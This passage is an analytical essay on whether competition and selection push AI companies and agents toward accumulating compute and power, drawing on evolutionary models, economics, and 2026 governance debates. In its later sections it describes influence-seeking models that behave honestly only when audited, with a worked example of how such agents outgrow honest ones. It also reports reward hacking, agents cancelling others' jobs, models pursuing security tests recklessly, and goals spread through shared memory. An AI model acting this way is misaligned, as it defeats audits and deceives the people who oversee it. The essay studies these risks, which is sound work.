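Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this objection about companies in general in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering someone who expected natural selection to continue forever because it needs only limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much selection those conditions would produce. His requirements for complex adaptations go beyond Lewontin's three conditions. Competitors must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how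 much they reproduce. The same characteristics must stay correlated with success, descendants must inherit them accurately over long periods, and newcomers must frequently make up a significant part of the population. These conditions must last for many generations.

Companies don't pass on their traits reliably. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection more than four generations back have been lost. DNA, by contrast, copies with about one error per hundred million letters. A gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be intact when another gene that depends on it appears. Even if companies copied themselves perfectly, Yudkowsky estimated, they would have had at most ten generations so far.

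He accepted that incompetent companies go bust, which makes the remaining ones more competent on average. But he compared this to how we are more likely to see stars that burn for a long time, even though nothing copies their features onto new stars. He compared the effects of design and bankruptcy in bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. People design companies in thousands of bits of detail, and bankruptcy contributes "a handful of additional bits". Picking one company out of five, for example, supplies at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits.

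### Sorting what already exists

Yudkowsky's argument is a convincing reason to doubt that competition among companies could produce an elaborate strategy for gaining resources. But the selection argument doesn't require competition to do that. A reader of his post gave the example of tiny self-copying robots that stop when a separate circuit switches them off. If one robot loses the circuit, its descendants multiply without limit, even though nothing complex has evolved. Similarly, engineers or training data may already have given some AI agents a habit of renting extra servers, and selection would only have to make that habit more common.

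The speed of this kind of sorting depends on the size of a variant's advantage and the length of a generation. If a variant starts at 1% of a population and grows faster than the rest by a fraction $s$ each generation, it reaches half the population after $\ln 99/\ln(1+s)$ generations. That is about 155 generations for a 3% advantage, 48 for a 10% advantage and 7 for a 100% advantage. Those 48 generations would take 24 years if a company released a new model every six months, but less than a year if it revised its agents' prompts every week.

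Computers remove one of Yudkowsky's obstacles by copying model weights exactly. But exact copies don't vary, and he argued that nanodevices would hardly evolve if they all carried perfect copies of the same instructions. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that copy themselves. Mutations in the weights broke the models, so populations either collapsed or switched mutation off and stopped evolving. According to the paper, tiny models can already evolve into narrow tools, but large, capable models are not on course to do so.

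Selection also has little effect if competitors are nearly the same. In the earlier example, developers reinvested 20%, 50% and 80% of their earnings, and selection raised the average rate by 4 percentage points in one period. Had they reinvested 78%, 80% and 82%, the rise would have been about 0.015 percentage points. The leading AI companies may be closer to the second case, since all of them want more compute. Most of the industry's growth would then come from what the companies have in common, including their fear of falling behind, and very little from selection among them.

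### Luck among five competitors

The Moran model, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958 to study genes in small populations, shows how much luck matters when a population is small. The population always has $N$ members. At each step, one member reproduces and one, chosen at random, dies. At first, only one member carries a new variant with relative fitness $r$, which makes it $r$ times as likely to reproduce as any other member. Eventually the variant either takes over or disappears.

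Whenever the number of copies changes, it is $r$ times as likely to rise as to fall. It follows that each extra copy adds $1/r$ times as much to the chance of a takeover as the copy before it. If the first copy has a chance $x$, the additions are $x$, $x/r$, $x/r^2$ and so on. All $N$ of them must add up to 1, because $N$ copies are a complete takeover. Summing the series gives

$$x = \frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^{N}}.$$

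If the variant has no advantage, every copy adds the same amount and the chance is $1/N$.

| Advantage of the variant | 5 competitors | 20 competitors | 1,000 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 20.4% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 24.0% | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Among five competitors, a 10% advantage raises a variant's chance of taking over from 20% to only 24%. A variant with a 10% disadvantage would still take over 16% of the time, so which variant wins is weak evidence of which traits were useful. Among 1,000 competitors, the same advantage makes a takeover about 90 times as likely as it would be by luck alone, and a variant with a 10% disadvantage has practically no chance.

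A useful variant is less likely to take over the larger population because it starts as one in 1,000 instead of one in five. If 200 of the 1,000 had the variant at the start, the same share as one company in five, a 10% advantage would make its takeover almost certain.

The analogy with companies is loose because companies differ in size, the AI industry is growing, and a company that fails doesn't turn into a copy of a rival. Five large companies may also behave like a bigger population, because the separate choices of millions of customers partly average out, though a failed product launch or a lender's refusal does not. The model also leaves out imitation, which can spread a trait to every company without any of them being replaced.

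The advantages could also be much larger than 10%. But we can't directly use a company's actual growth, such as Anthropic's gain in revenue share over OpenAI, as $r$ in the formula, because it includes luck.

### Do markets leave only profit-maximisers?

Economists have argued about the strength of market selection since Alchian's 1950 paper. He claimed only that success comes from among the actions people have actually tried, which may not include the best possible one. He compared a firm that learns by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

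Milton Friedman went further in 1953, concluding that firms "behave as if they were seeking rationally to maximize their expected returns" (quoted in Dutta and Radner, 1999, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*). If he was right, we could predict what AI companies will do from what is profitable, without knowing anything about their managers. But Friedman made an exception for firms that survive on outside funding, as the leading independent AI developers have done for years. Competition for investment could favour companies that are good at making profits or companies that are good at raising money, and the two may seek different amounts of compute.

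Dutta and Radner explain why even ordinary firms that maximise profit may not survive. In their model, each extra dollar a firm keeps is worth less to it than the one before. The most profitable policy is to keep earnings until the firm's capital reaches a certain limit, then pay out everything above it. Because capital never passes that limit, a run of losses eventually wipes it out. Owners who pay out less can build up enough capital to survive such runs.

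In a simple example, a firm starts with 5 units of capital and each period has a 60% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 40% chance of losing 1. If it pays out everything above 5 units, it will eventually fail, after 74 periods on average. If it instead pays out 0.1 units every period and keeps the rest, it has roughly a two-in-three chance of never failing.

This is the closest the economic debate comes to showing selection for gathering resources. But in the model, capital protects a firm because the firm can use it to cover losses. Long compute contracts can make a developer more vulnerable, since it has to keep paying when revenue falls. The model favours a company like Google, which can cover AI losses from its other businesses, over a start-up that has committed its cash to chips.

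The result also requires investors to accept less than the highest possible return. Dutta and Radner think investors usually will, because the most productive firms are scarce. If anyone could copy the best firm instantly and without limit, only profit-maximisers would get funding. Shareholders could also take over a firm whose managers hoard too much. An AI developer that must raise money every year faces pressure from investors more often than the firms in the basic model, which raise money once.

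### Competition that changes firms without removing them

Competition can be strong even where selection is weak. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,170 American dealers of one car manufacturer from 2017 to 2019. The manufacturer offered two bonus contracts, and dealers chose the less profitable one 20% of the time, at an average cost of $18,453 a year. The paper estimates that dealers would make this mistake 34% of the time under local monopoly and 16% of the time under perfect competition.

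Very little of the improvement came from bad dealers closing. When Huffman and colleagues looked only at dealers that stayed in business throughout, the effect of competition was nearly the same. Dealers with more competition seem to have been more attentive. In the Price equation, this improvement counts as transmission because the firms themselves changed.

The finding supports the industry-level claim, because a few AI companies could push one another toward more compute even if none ever failed. It doesn't support the idea that selection can produce this result without anyone's foresight, since the dealers were trying to make money and corrected their own mistakes. Their problem was also easier than that of AI developers, because a dealer can check last year's sales against two contracts, while a developer may wait years to learn whether a data centre was worth building. Three years is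 also a short time to look for the effects of closures.

### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose rejected biological analogies for firms in 1952. A blog post, *Economics and Biology* (2020), reproduces the part of her argument most relevant to the strength of selection. Darwin inferred a struggle for existence from the fact that organisms tend to multiply geometrically while their numbers stay roughly constant. Nothing ensures that people will likewise found more firms than can survive. Economists explain competition by assuming that business people want to make money. Penrose argued that a theory in which people act at random therefore can't explain why firms compete at all.

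She seems right about AI companies. New frontier developers appear only when founders and investors expect a return on a very expensive project, and competition would weaken if they stopped expecting one. Copies of AI models are more like Darwin's organisms. Anyone with the weights can make as many copies as they like, so the number people want to run can easily exceed what available chips can support. Her objection is therefore weaker for AI agents than for the companies that build them.

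She also had a political worry about biological analogies. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, a study of her paper's background, describes her as a critic of social Darwinism who thought that such analogies gave the growth of firms an aura of "naturalness" and inevitability. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had described the growth of a large business as the survival of the fittest and a law of God. An AI executive could use the selection argument to excuse a company's growth in the same way. Penrose later became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics, but her warning still applies, because weak selection among a few companies leaves their managers with real choices.

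### Where the numbers are larger

People make far more variants of existing models than companies make frontier models. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a platform for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. Many of the models were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than models picked at random, which is evidence of heredity. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so people must be changing models in similar directions.

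For example, a fine-tuned model's documentation is about half as long as its parent's. Licences also tend to become less restrictive. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 cases where one model was derived from another, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. This loosening of licences gives the harm claim a little support, because a developer's restrictions can disappear as other people pass the model on.

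Nobody planned these trends for the platform as a whole, but they are weak evidence of selection because they come from comparing parent models with their own descendants. Testing for selection would mean checking whether models with short documentation or loose licences have more descendants than others. Laufer and colleagues also measured labels and descriptions, not how the models behave.

Many of the 2 million variants have no descendants, so the number that matter is smaller. One IBM model in the study had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own. Even a perfect choice of the best among 2 million would supply only about 21 bits of information, which is plenty for choosing among habits but far too little to specify an elaborate new strategy.

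Prompts and deployed agents are both numerous and quickly replaced. Pilgrim and colleagues changed the behaviour of populations of only 20 agents in 25 rounds by altering prompts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who choose and instruct AI assistants by imitating users who are doing well. A successful combination of model and instructions can spread through the population without any company failing or retraining a model. The paper predicts where the population will tend to settle, but not how long that will take.

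Luck also matters in this model, because when the assistants interact in small groups, their results depend partly on which others they meet. In large groups, that luck averages out. Likewise, a business will select agents more reliably if it judges each one by thousands of jobs rather than three. The model-level claim is therefore more plausible for habits that prompts can switch on than for new abilities, which usually require a new model.

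### A small corner of the possible designs

Another reason to expect selection to have limited effects, according to an argument published online in 2026, is that developers try only a tiny fraction of possible AI designs. If they picked highly intelligent systems at random from all possible designs and made them compete for scarce resources, ruthless ones would probably win. But frontier models are extremely expensive, each company builds on its previous work, and smaller developers often imitate the leaders. The first AI system to surpass people in general ability will therefore probably be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT, and its goals, if it has any, will come from its training.

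Alchian's point that selection works only on actions actually tried supports this argument. Competition can't favor a design that nobody has built, and a few companies making similar models will leave most possible designs untried, good and bad. Anyone who predicts that selection alone will produce an exotic, ruthless AI has to explain how such an AI would arise in the first place.

But resource-seeking behavior such as padding a bill or recommending the developer's own services is a small change from what current models already do. A narrow range of designs can also let such behavior persist. If every leading model pads its work, customers can't switch to one that doesn't, so selection can't remove the padding.

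The argument also assumes that weaker models hardly matter because stronger ones will outcompete them. This assumption is reasonable for a contest over control of the world, but less so for ordinary business, where a cheaper model is often good enough. The argument does allow for an important exception, in which people could give money and internet access to large numbers of simple agents whose prompts spread like viruses. Such agents would be cheap to copy and alter, and new ones could appear every day, so they would come much closer to meeting Yudkowsky's conditions than companies do.

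## Would competition produce a goal-directed agent anyway?

Simple agents whose prompts spread like viruses could gather money and compute without planning to. But an agent that planned might gather them faster, and competition would then favour it. In that case, the lack of a goal-directed agent would be only a stage in AI development, and the older argument about agents with goals would apply after all.

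If any planning counts as goal-directed, goal-directed agents already exist. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, it lists the steps, carries them out and checks the result. It represents an outcome and chooses actions to bring it about, but its goal ends with the job. The older argument is about agents with long-range aims of their own, which would pursue some outcome from one job to the next even though nobody had asked for it. A booking agent that compares 200 flights to find the cheapest has a bounded goal. It would have a long-range aim if it instead recommended whichever flights would keep it in service next year.

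*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes modelling it as something that emerges from interactions between agents. There may therefore be no clear moment at which AI systems become agents. But people can still observe whether a system keeps pursuing an outcome after its job is over, which matters more for control than whether they call it an agent.

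### Why buyers want agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern calls such systems tool AIs and expects them to lose to agents for two reasons.

One reason to remove human supervisors is that they slow the work down. If a supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can't become more than twice as fast while the supervisor stays. The supervisor may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human players once added a lot by choosing among the moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, more and more wins came from exploiting the other side's human mistakes,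 some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions helps a system find answers. Suppose one of 1,000 successive changes to a program introduced a fault. To be sure of finding that change, a system that has to list all its tests in advance needs 999 of them. One that picks each test after seeing the last result needs only ten, because each test can halve the number of changes that might be at fault.

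Gwern adds that an agent can imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This has the same weakness as Hendrycks's argument about constraints, because customers may trust a tool with information or access they would deny an agent. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may delay people from adopting agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

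Gwern's case is strong for agents that act within a task and much weaker for agents with long-range aims. The system that finds the faulty change doesn't need to have goals for anything that happens afterwards. Gwern even counts a neural network's selecting which parts of its input to focus on as a kind of agency.

People have long-range goals and will want AI that helps achieve them. But the AI doesn't have to pursue those goals on its own, as long as it and the person together do. For example, a manager could decide each morning what an agent should do, and the agent could plan only for that day. This arrangement becomes less attractive as the agent gets better than the manager at deciding what to do next, because the manager's decisions then hold it back.

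Long-range aims are also harder to train. Developers can run thousands of one-hour programming jobs in a day and reward the successes. To train an AI the same way to run a company, they would need many complete attempts, each lasting years. Developers may find a way around this, for example by training on parts of the job and relying on the model to generalise, but competition can't favour an ability that no developer has yet produced.

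### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which AI surpasses human ability through a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and AI research. Each service completes a bounded task with limited time and money. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and making it far more intelligent would not give it a reason to acquire more resources. Gathering resources for later would waste time and money, so developers who optimise a service for its task will tend to remove such behaviour.

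Drexler still expects resource acquisition and self-preservation to reappear as "tropisms" of the whole system, a word biologists use for growth such as a plant's bending toward light. AI services typically acquire resources by being useful to customers, or else by theft or fraud, and the best way for them to avoid being discarded is to do valuable work. He writes that the world economy already pursues these goals, and that it would be a mistake to treat it as an agent with a will. So although he doubts that AI needs any drive for power, his view is close to the industry-level claim. If AI continued to fit his description, there would still be no goal-directed agent with long-range aims.

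He gives a reason to think leaders could keep their authority over strategy without falling behind. Competition will push people to let AI control missile defence and high-speed trading, where delay is a serious disadvantage. Strategy is slower and leaves people time to choose, so an AI that can make excellent decisions can offer them excellent options instead. American planners, for example, have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast counterstrike.

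The list of options is the weak point, because a leader who picks from it in seconds has handed much of the decision to whatever wrote it. Drexler accepts that competition may favour AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". Some buyers may also want the open-ended agent that he considers unnecessary. He describes a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts, which could bet on a price falling and then crash a power grid. A company that sells real products can manage with bounded services, but someone who just wants more money and doesn't much care how they get it has a reason to buy an open-ended agent.

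### What developers were using in 2026

Buyers have chosen agents on a large scale. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. By late 2026, leading models worked alone or in large teams and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

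They were also doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated in November that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code that serves models. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

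Gwern was right about what people would buy, but the products look more like Drexler's services than like agents with their own aims. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that "agentic" workflows organise work on tasks rather than pursue goals autonomously. OpenAI's figures fit that description, since they measure success at tasks people handed over.

AI-led research nevertheless weakens the comparison with breeding, which relies on people deciding how to change each generation. If Claude leads a quarter of the work on its successors, it makes some of those decisions. That brings AI development a little closer to Harris's model, where programs design their successors and people control only the compute.

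### How selection could create an agent

Paul Christiano, who later challenged Critch's account of harm, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) how training might produce agents that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. Once the search includes policies that understand the world, it may find one that seeks influence. That policy will try to score well because high-scoring policies are used more widely. It can then score as well as a policy that simply does what the developers want, and selecting by score would not favor either one.

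Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many goals would lead a system to do so, whereas the developers' intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies policies gradually, so a model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

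He writes that the same reasoning applies whether an algorithm is adjusting a single model or engineers are tinkering with an automated company. A comment on his post makes the connection with selection more directly, saying that systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so selection favours them unless people weed them out.

An influence-seeker is also harder to remove than an agent that acts out of habit. In the earlier example of agents that pad their bills, subtle padding made an agent grow 7.5% more than an honest one in each round, and padding that customers caught half the time made it grow 15% less. Suppose customers run a strict audit every second round that catches even subtle padding half the time. An agent that pads out of habit multiplies its size relative to honest agents by $1.075 \times 0.85$, or about 0.91, every two rounds. After 30 rounds it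 has shrunk to about a quarter of its original relative size. An influence-seeker that recognises audits and bills honestly during them multiplies its relative size by 1.075 every two rounds, so after 30 rounds it is about three times as large.

In this example, the audits remove the habit and give the planner an advantage. The planner loses that advantage if customers make audits impossible to recognise, or if recognising them uses resources that would otherwise have increased its growth by about 4% a round. But an agent that used those resources only occasionally could still have an advantage. Selection can therefore begin with unintended habits and end up favouring systems that understand why they are behaving well.

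Competition between developers could have a similar effect during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AI systems that aim to do well in training or be deployed. A reward-seeker wants the highest score on its current task, while an influence-seeker wants its own way of thinking to stay in use and will give up some score for that. Developers could expose a reward-seeker with an "honest test", truthfully offering a model control over its own training in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum, but an influence-seeker would refuse because accepting might lead developers to replace it.

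Developers who find a reward-seeker can release it anyway, train it until the warning signs disappear, or keep looking for a better method and perhaps lose the race. Redwood Research warns that competition may push them to train away the signs, which risks producing an influence-seeker that they can't detect. But it also suggests that selection might not produce long-range aims, because a "schemer", which scores well only because this serves some later goal, needs extra reasoning about when to stop cooperating. A model that never uses that reasoning in training may lose it, and then pursue only a high score.

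Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn from text to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, this later training starts from something resembling a person. That would weaken Christiano's point that many possible goals lead to influence-seeking, but not eliminate it, because many of the people in those texts want money and status, and developers who compete for customers may refine the Assistant in that direction.

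### Why models rarely seek power yet

Part of the explanation may be that most AI tasks are too short for gathering power to be worthwhile. Someone who has a week to study for an exam doesn't start a company first, though someone who has 30 years to reform a government might. Current models are also not good enough at large-scale theft or escape for attempts to be worth their time. A short calculation combines these two explanations. Suppose a job takes $T$ hours. The agent can spend $d$ hours trying to get more resources, with a probability $p$ of success, and success makes the rest of the job $k$ times as fast. The attempt saves time on average when

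$$T > \frac{d}{p\,(1-1/k)}.$$

If the attempt takes ten hours, has a 50% chance of success and would double the agent's speed, it is worthwhile only if the job would otherwise take more than 40 hours. With a 5% chance of success, the job would have to take more than 400 hours. The formula leaves out scruples and punishment, which would raise both thresholds.

The tasks that AI models can complete are getting longer. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that would take an engineer two hours, and that length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about ten hours by December 2026, which is consistent with what models can now do. The formula also shows that small-scale resource-seeking can be worthwhile even on short tasks. If an agent can spend six minutes on an attempt to get extra compute that has a 50% chance of success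 and would double its speed, the attempt saves time on average for any job that would otherwise take more than 24 minutes.

Recent behaviour fits this pattern. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs to free up a shared token budget, though each had only one night's work to do. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic examined four cases from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The models' behaviour in these cases can be explained without an aim that outlasted the test.

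Evidence of longer-range aims is thinner. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. That month METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, the lack of serious power-seeking today is weak evidence about how more capable models will behave.

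Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. It considers models with such motives safer than schemers, because their aims are often short-range and easy to satisfy, but still a serious concern. The main near-term risk is that they try to do well only where someone can check, which could give developers false confidence in safety research done by AI. Far more capable models might take control even with modest aims, if that became the surest way to achieve them. A model's motives may also become more ambitious during use. For example, one copy might adopt a new goal during a difficult assignment, then pass it to other copies through shared notes or memory. A character trait spread in roughly this way when xAI's chatbot Grok went through a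 period of often calling itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. A goal that led copies to write it into their shared notes would spread through selection, whether or not the first copy had planned it.

### If long-range agents become common

Once agents have long-range aims, instrumental convergence gives a direct reason to expect them to seek resources. The selection argument helps explain where those aims come from. Bostrom's convergence argument applies to almost any final goal, including making paperclips, but competition favours aims that lead investors and customers to pay for more agents like them. Those aims could include scruples if customers pay extra for trustworthiness.

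The selection argument also explains why deleting one dangerous agent might not be enough. If developers detect and delete an influence-seeker, whatever rewarded its behaviour remains, and the next round of training may produce another. This prediction doesn't follow from an argument that starts with a particular agent's goal.

The claim that competition could drive the AI industry as a whole to accumulate resources hardly depends on whether it also produces a goal-directed agent. An agent that works for two hours and then stops still needs chips, and a researcher who spends $2,400 a day on such agents adds to the demand for chips whether or not any of the agents has goals. The industry could keep accumulating compute indefinitely even if every agent stopped after a limited task.

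But the comparison with bacteria or plants would break down if agents with long-range aims emerged. Unlike a model with an inherited habit, such an agent changes its methods as soon as the rewards change, and it may behave differently when it thinks someone is checking. The agentless argument is therefore best read as explaining how resource-seeking can begin, since the same competition may later produce agents that seek resources on purpose.

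## Can developers or governments weaken the pressure?

People control the money, the chips and the rules, so they can change what competition rewards. A developer can slow down, an investor can back a more careful company, and a government can ban a product. But all three have rivals, and a measure that puts its adopters at a disadvantage may not last. Some proposed measures would slow the race between developers. Others would change what customers and funders reward, or restrict who can copy a model.

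### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

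The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the estimate assumes research continues during the delay, and says it is probably slightly too low. Anthropic can use any better methods its researchers find in that time when it starts training the next model. The main loss is the help the model would have given the researchers if it had arrived earlier.

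A calculation much simpler than the group's model shows how six weeks can shrink to two days. If a new model makes research $a$ times as fast, receiving it $D$ days late postpones later results by

$$D\left(1-\frac{1}{a}\right).$$

If a model speeds up research by 5%, the loss from a 42-day delay is two days. If it speeds up research by 50%, the loss is 14 days. The loss reaches the full 42 days only if all research stops.

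Waiting after every new model has a larger effect, because the delays add up. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model. The table compares their results with the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Superintelligence (ASI) here means AI far beyond human ability.

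| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait after every model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

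The figures all come from versions of one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They assume that developers keep the waits in place throughout the rapid progress. Even then the delays are modest, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Independently of this model, a developer acting alone is also limited by how close its competitors are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped for two years, another American company would probably reach the same capabilities within months. If every American company stopped, a Chinese one might do so within about a year.

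Those limits are too strict if followers depend on the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that restrictions on American companies would slow Chinese companies too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China.

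The estimate of two to three days measures only how much the delay slows progress towards dangerous capabilities, not how much safer Anthropic's next model will be. Six weeks of security work could be well worth doing if it stops someone from stealing the model's weights, because a thief could run as many copies as their chips allowed.

### Pacts between competitors

Many people in the industry want to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. A binding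 pact would change the payoffs in the race models, because a developer that slowed down would no longer expect its rivals to overtake it.

Competition law makes such a pact risky, because an agreement between rivals to hold back better products resembles a cartel, whatever their motive. By about a week after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had filed a proposed class action alleging that the developers had illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). The allegation doesn't prove there was an agreement, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from making one.

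AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

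The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The aims of reducing danger and preserving competition also conflict. In the Chicago model of the race to AGI, fewer firms can mean less danger, but competition law exists largely to stop a few firms from dividing up a market.

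The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gathered the views of competition-law experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from the agencies that enforce it. For example, companies could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

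Another doubted that agencies or courts are allowed to weigh safety against a loss of competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A professional society of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected that defence. A pact to share test results or security methods therefore looks much safer legally than a pact to delay products, although delaying products would do more to slow the race.

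### Rules for every developer

A government can avoid this legal problem by imposing the same limit on every company, as one of the Chamber's experts recommended. So far, most commitments have been voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Washington was considering making the accord legally binding, but checking whether companies work carefully doesn't limit their speed.

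Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signers. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

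The Paris Call could easily survive competition because keeping its promises requires very little of a developer. For the same reason, it does little to weaken the pressure, though shared alerts could help developers avoid one another's mistakes. If the signers added a real limit on how fast they develop AI, Google and Meta could keep going and take the signers' customers.

The US government has more direct power over releases. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return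 until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These cases are good evidence that a leading developer can be stopped. They are weaker evidence that the government can slow the race. A developer whose model is waiting for release can still use it for research, so early access may delay sales without delaying the next model. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use as well.

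How the government uses its power could also create a new kind of selection. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If developers don't know what the tests require, or whether their rivals face the same ones, good relations with officials may become as valuable as a safe model.

Competition between countries can also weaken national rules. In one version of Critch's production web, countries with stricter rules must loosen them or lose importance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict China's access to chips. The restrictions could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution, but they could also make China less willing to agree.

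### Changing what customers and investors reward

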